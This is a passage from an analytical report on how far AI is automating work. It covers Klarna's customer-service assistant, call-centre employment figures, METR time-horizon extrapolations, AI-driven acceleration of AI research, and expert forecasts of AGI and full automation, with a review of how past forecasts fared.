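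By those figures, the cases AI handled were short. If 700 agents each worked 21 eight-hour days a month, they would have about three minutes for each of the 2.3 million chats. The remaining third of chats probably took longer, since human agents tend to get the complicated cases. If each of those took nine minutes, AI was handling two-thirds of the chats but doing only 40% of the work.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered, and he promised to invest in human support. But Klarna only partly retreated from AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that it was still not replacing employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents. The AI assistant still handled two-thirds of inquiries, and CX Dive reports that one aim of the new human service was to replace the thousands of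 outsourced workers Klarna was using. By early 2026 the company said the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*.

Much of the increase from 700 to 850 may have come from more customers rather than more automation, because the assistant's share of cases was about two-thirds both in its first month and more than a year later. Klarna also says that response times improved by 82% and repeat problems fell by 25%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Siemiatkowski, because an assistant can be faster and better at simple questions while customers with difficult ones get worse service.

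All these numbers come from Klarna. Its chief executive had used an AI version of himself to present the company's results, to make the point that AI could eventually replace all jobs. His admission about quality is more convincing than the rest because it went against that message.

### Fewer workers or an automated role

The number of customer service representatives in the United States fell by 3.7% over two years, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. The magazine's contributor thinks the true fall is closer to 10%. The decline began in 2024, as AI was becoming more widespread, but the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. Between 30% and 45% of US contact centre staff leave each year, and employers have more than 750,000 vacancies to fill. They could have made the whole 3.7% cut without dismissing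 anybody, by leaving about one vacancy in 14 unfilled.

Offshore employment has grown instead. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, calls it "still skyrocketing". In the Philippines, call centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. That is an average of almost 8% a year, but much of the period came before AI chatbots were in wide use, and growth since then may have been faster or slower.

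Economists quoted by Outsource Accelerator suggest that AI makes customer service cheaper, so companies provide more of it. Companies in rich countries may also be moving jobs abroad. Employment totals for the two countries don't show which explanation is right, and both could be true.

None of these figures measures how many roles AI has automated. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the work at a call centre with 100 employees. If the number of cases stays the same, the centre needs 60 people. If cheaper service brings in 70% more cases, it needs 102. Employment can therefore rise while AI takes over a large part of the work. It can also fall by 40% without AI fully automating the role, because the remaining 60 people still handle cases that AI can't.

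By that standard, Klarna has fully automated many individual cases but not the job of a customer service agent, which is consistent with the objection.

### How often people delegate whole tasks

Usage records show more directly what people hand over to AI, but the most detailed ones from 2026 cover programmers and AI researchers. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's data, people in these fields commonly delegate whole tasks, but they still decide what needs doing and often step in while the agent works.

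Such records can't show what happens outside the software. A bookkeeper who asks an agent to reconcile an account and accepts its first answer appears to have delegated the whole task, even if they then spend 20 minutes checking the answer on paper. A back-and-forth with an agent could come from someone doing half the work or from someone who kept changing their mind.

The records also leave out work that nobody gives to AI. If an agent completes 90% of the tasks it receives without help, and those tasks make up a tenth of an employee's week, it does about 9% of the job. The gap between how much code programmers write and how much finished software they release suggests that even a very large amount of delegated work may be a small part of the job.

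### What the handed-over work has in common

Klarna's chats were short, so an error in one rarely affected the next. A customer who gets a useless answer usually writes again soon, so the company learns that something went wrong. Most mistakes lead to a refund or some lost goodwill. A person can take over cases the assistant can't handle, so it doesn't have to succeed at everything. In the earlier formula for when delegation is worthwhile, quick complaints reduce the share of failures that go unnoticed, and minor mistakes reduce the loss from each failure.

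An office vending machine has most of these features too. The owner can see within days whether a product sells, and an agent that sells a tungsten cube too cheaply loses money only on that cube. Luna's shop was different because a bad choice about what kind of shop to run could take months to become obvious and would affect every later decision about stock and staff.

Companies start with the easiest work, so we can't tell from the present pattern where automation will stop. But the pattern helps explain why AI can take over part of a job long before the rest. In a bookkeeping firm, answering suppliers who ask when they will be paid is much like the customer service work Klarna gave to AI. The questions are short, a supplier given the wrong date will soon email again, and a bookkeeper can handle any dispute. A bookkeeper can also step in during the monthly close, but that task is long, and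 an insurance premium posted to the wrong account may go unnoticed until after the company has filed its tax return.

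## Forecasts of when whole jobs will be automated

The simplest forecasts assume that the time horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate. If the horizon is H hours now and doubles every D months, the wait until it reaches L hours is

D × log₂(L/H)

The table shows how much the answer depends on H and D. One starting point is about 40 hours, the work week that METR reported in November 2026 for a 50% chance of success. The other is 12 minutes, which follows from Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal data for an 80% chance of success on real work. The doubling times are 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, and seven months, the figure in its original paper. The dates count from late November 2026.

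| From | To | Doublings | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours at 50% | A working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
| 40 hours at 50% | A working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months (mid-2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| 12 minutes at 80% | A work week (40 hours) | 7.6 | 28 months (early 2029) | 54 months (mid-2031) |
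| 12 minutes at 80% | A working month | 9.7 | 35 months (late 2029) | 68 months (mid-2032) |
| 12 minutes at 80% | A working year | 13.3 | 48 months (late 2030) | 93 months (mid-2034) |

The lines that start from 40 hours apply to tasks like METR's, which are mostly technical, and require only a 50% chance of success. They also assume that METR's estimates of how long people take to do its longest tasks are accurate.

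The lines that start from 12 minutes are based on a stricter standard and on work that somebody wanted done. But the dates in them depend on the assumption that the horizon on such work grows as fast as the horizon on benchmarks. OpenAI's success rates for March and October are consistent with that assumption, but also with an 80% horizon that barely grew. If it barely grew, these dates are far too early. The starting point matters less than the growth rate. Starting at 28 minutes, which the same success rates give under a different curve, makes every date only four months earlier at the faster pace or nine months earlier at the slower one.

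None of these dates is a forecast for automating a whole job. A bookkeeper has no single task that takes a year, so in that respect a 2,000-hour horizon is more than the job requires, but the accounts have to be right nearly every month. Suppose the monthly close takes a person 20 hours and the owner wants it right 99% of the time. If the half-life model holds, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 1,380 hours, which is 18 or 36 months away at the two rates. If the agent's success rate instead falls with task length as gradually as it does in METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the wait is 37 or 72 months. Both calculations assume that agents improve as fast at bookkeeping as at software, and both leave out everything in the job that isn't on a task list.

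Forecasters who work from time horizons have to choose how long a horizon AI would need to automate a job, and the choice is partly guesswork. The AI Futures Project is a research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group has tried to forecast when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon needed for this milestone from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that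 any finite horizon would correspond to the milestone, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

### The argument that growth will accelerate

An agent that can work alone for a month has to plan, keep good notes and notice when it is on the wrong track. The same skills would help it with much of a year-long project, so each doubling of task length may require fewer new abilities than the one before, and therefore take less time. There is also a logical reason to expect progress to accelerate at some point, because an AI system that could do everything people can do, at any length, would have no finite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a steady rate always remains finite.

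Small changes in the doubling time make a big difference over many doublings. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon grows from 12 minutes to 2,000 hours in 48 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, this takes 27 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 36. If each takes 10% more time, it takes 92 months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead report that people strongly disagree about whether to expect doubling times to keep getting shorter. The fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to less than four fits that pattern, but METR changed its tasks along the way. In Newman's experience, very large projects demand skills that smaller ones don't, which is a reason to doubt that doublings will keep speeding up.

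Growth could also accelerate because AI helps build better AI. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

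Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models doesn't explain it. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

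This finding is not a reason to halve the 3.6-month doubling time again, because METR measured that rate on models from the same period of fast progress. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex real-world work. The finding matters for forecasts because a speed-up caused by AI could lead to further speed-ups.

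Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much help researchers must be getting from AI. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to growth. If compute keeps growing as before but their product grows twice as fast, algorithms must be improving three times as fast. Progress on algorithms needs both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that rate through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

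Cotra's range for this step is four to nine times, but the figure rises to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff informally report, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once growth in computing for experiments is included. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more of this computing as well. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, while doubling both raises it by 100%. METR's finding about training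 compute doesn't rule this explanation in or out, because computing for experiments could have grown faster even if computing for training didn't. However, Tadepalli infers the growth from Anthropic's incentives, and a company that wants more chips can't always get them.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

METR's report led some forecasters to change their dates by a year or more within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute 80% of a 90% speed-up in progress to AI, and so calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. That level of acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this much acceleration by November at under 4%.

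All the forecasters in the group now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the group, gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

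The group reached its dates in several ways. Extending recent gains in research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027, and extending what staff say about their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate. These dates are fairly close, but the methods aren't independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic, some of which consists of staff's impressions or Claude's own ratings.

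The superhuman researcher is also a less demanding milestone than it sounds. Lifland and colleagues place it at roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. People might still improve the results of a company that used both. So even if the forecast is right, it doesn't mean that an AI company could dismiss its researchers without losing anything, let alone that an accounting firm could dismiss its accountants. The forecast about white-collar work covers both jobs, and the group's range for it includes probabilities below 50%.

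Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Reasons to expect slower progress

Some recent gains may be hard to repeat because they came from a large expansion of reinforcement learning in 2024 and 2025, when it was a small part of what AI companies spent on training. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the computing, a company can increase it tenfold and raise its total training bill by only 9%. Once it takes up half, the same increase makes the total bill 5.5 times as large. Progress from this expansion should therefore slow as reinforcement learning becomes a large share of the total. METR's November results show no return to a seven-month doubling time,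 but they don't rule one out for 2027.

A similar argument applies to the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may have got ahead of the trend by using an unusually large amount of computing for one model, in which case progress would slow again with later models. The article found no reliable figures for how much computing Anthropic used.

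Total computing can't keep growing at the recent rate forever either, because each increase costs more than the last. Even Lifland and Kokotajlo, who expect fast progress, wrote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that they expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, and that this would slow AI progress unless AI made up the difference.

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, argued for timelines of several decades and did not expect remote work to be fully automated until around 2045. Erdil reasoned partly that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a sudden abundance of AI researchers would soon be limited by computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the strongest version of this view is now untenable, because Anthropic roughly doubled its pace through extra labour without being held back by a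 lack of computing power. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later, and Davidson considers an ever-accelerating feedback loop far from inevitable. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic expanded its computing power for experiments at the same time, the evidence against Erdil's view is weaker than Davidson supposes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton reliability study, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will be slow even if the models improve quickly. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, for example, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, and they expect people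 to be increasingly employed to specify and oversee what AI does. They expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes are dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor can be right even if the AI Futures Project is also right about white-collar work. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be *able* to do all such work, while Narayanan and Kapoor forecast when organisations will have changed enough to let it. The later date is the one that matters to an employee. The comparison with electricity is imperfect, though, because a firm can start using a better model the day it comes out, and the model could help redesign the work.

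### General AI, all tasks and all occupations

Heads of AI laboratories usually forecast when AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is defined by what a system can do. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, another founder, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg has used that term for an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, and a typical person can't close a firm's books without training. Even if both forecasts come true, neither gives a date for automating all jobs.

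Survey forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers from six leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some when AI would be able to accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, which it called "full automation of labor". *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, a prediction-market page, reports that the researchers' combined forecasts gave an even chance of automating every task by the late 2040s and every occupation by 2116.

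Both questions are about what is feasible, so slow adoption can't explain the gap of almost 70 years. If an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. Perhaps respondents who read the word "occupation" think of what a job requires beyond its separate tasks. Or perhaps few of them have a settled view, and the wording of the question affects their answers. The changes between surveys suggest the second explanation. In 2022 the researchers had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the date for occupations moved by 48 years in little more than a year.

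AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to both questions and giving a range. When their answers are combined, the experts thought it 20% likely that automating all tasks or occupations would be feasible by 2048, and 80% likely by 2103. The occupations include surgeon and plumber, so these dates should be later than those for office work.

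*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a newer monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. One question described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of rapid progress. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was closest to what had happened. The organisers first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected it after a reader pointed out that the experts had been predicting one another's opinions. The two measures differ because someone who was certain that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of colleagues to disagree.

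### How earlier forecasts have done

Most forecasts of the past two years underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, but in August 2025 expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, and it scored 94% by September of that year.

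Time horizons have also grown faster than forecast. Most forecasters on the panel expected an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Cotra's January forecast of about 24 hours at 50% success required a little over two doublings from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours. There had been nearly three by November, if METR's old and new tasks are comparable.

In August 2025, Greenblatt thought it unlikely that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028 (Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Starting from three hours in April 2026, a 3.6-month doubling time reaches 167 hours, about a month of work, in about January 2028. The trend is now roughly in line with the outcome Greenblatt thought unlikely, at least for METR's kind of task. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,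 2026) reports that Greenblatt also expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

*AI 2027* has done better than most forecasts, although it predicted faster progress than occurred on most of the measures its writers checked. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on its quantitative predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

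Kokotajlo also made an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), that proved fairly accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history", though the blog's author helped write *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral reviewer.

The group has a good record, but its current dates are unstable. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group changed its dates again. Each change was based on real evidence, but anyone who planned around the December dates would have had to redo the plan within four months. The next year's evidence could move the dates just as far in either direction.

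Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. Adoption has run slightly ahead of expectations, but from a low level. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. The worst underestimates were about mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and AI companies can train on it. Those misses could justify earlier dates in all forecasts for such work, but they are a much weaker reason to expect a company to close its accounts without a bookkeeper any sooner.
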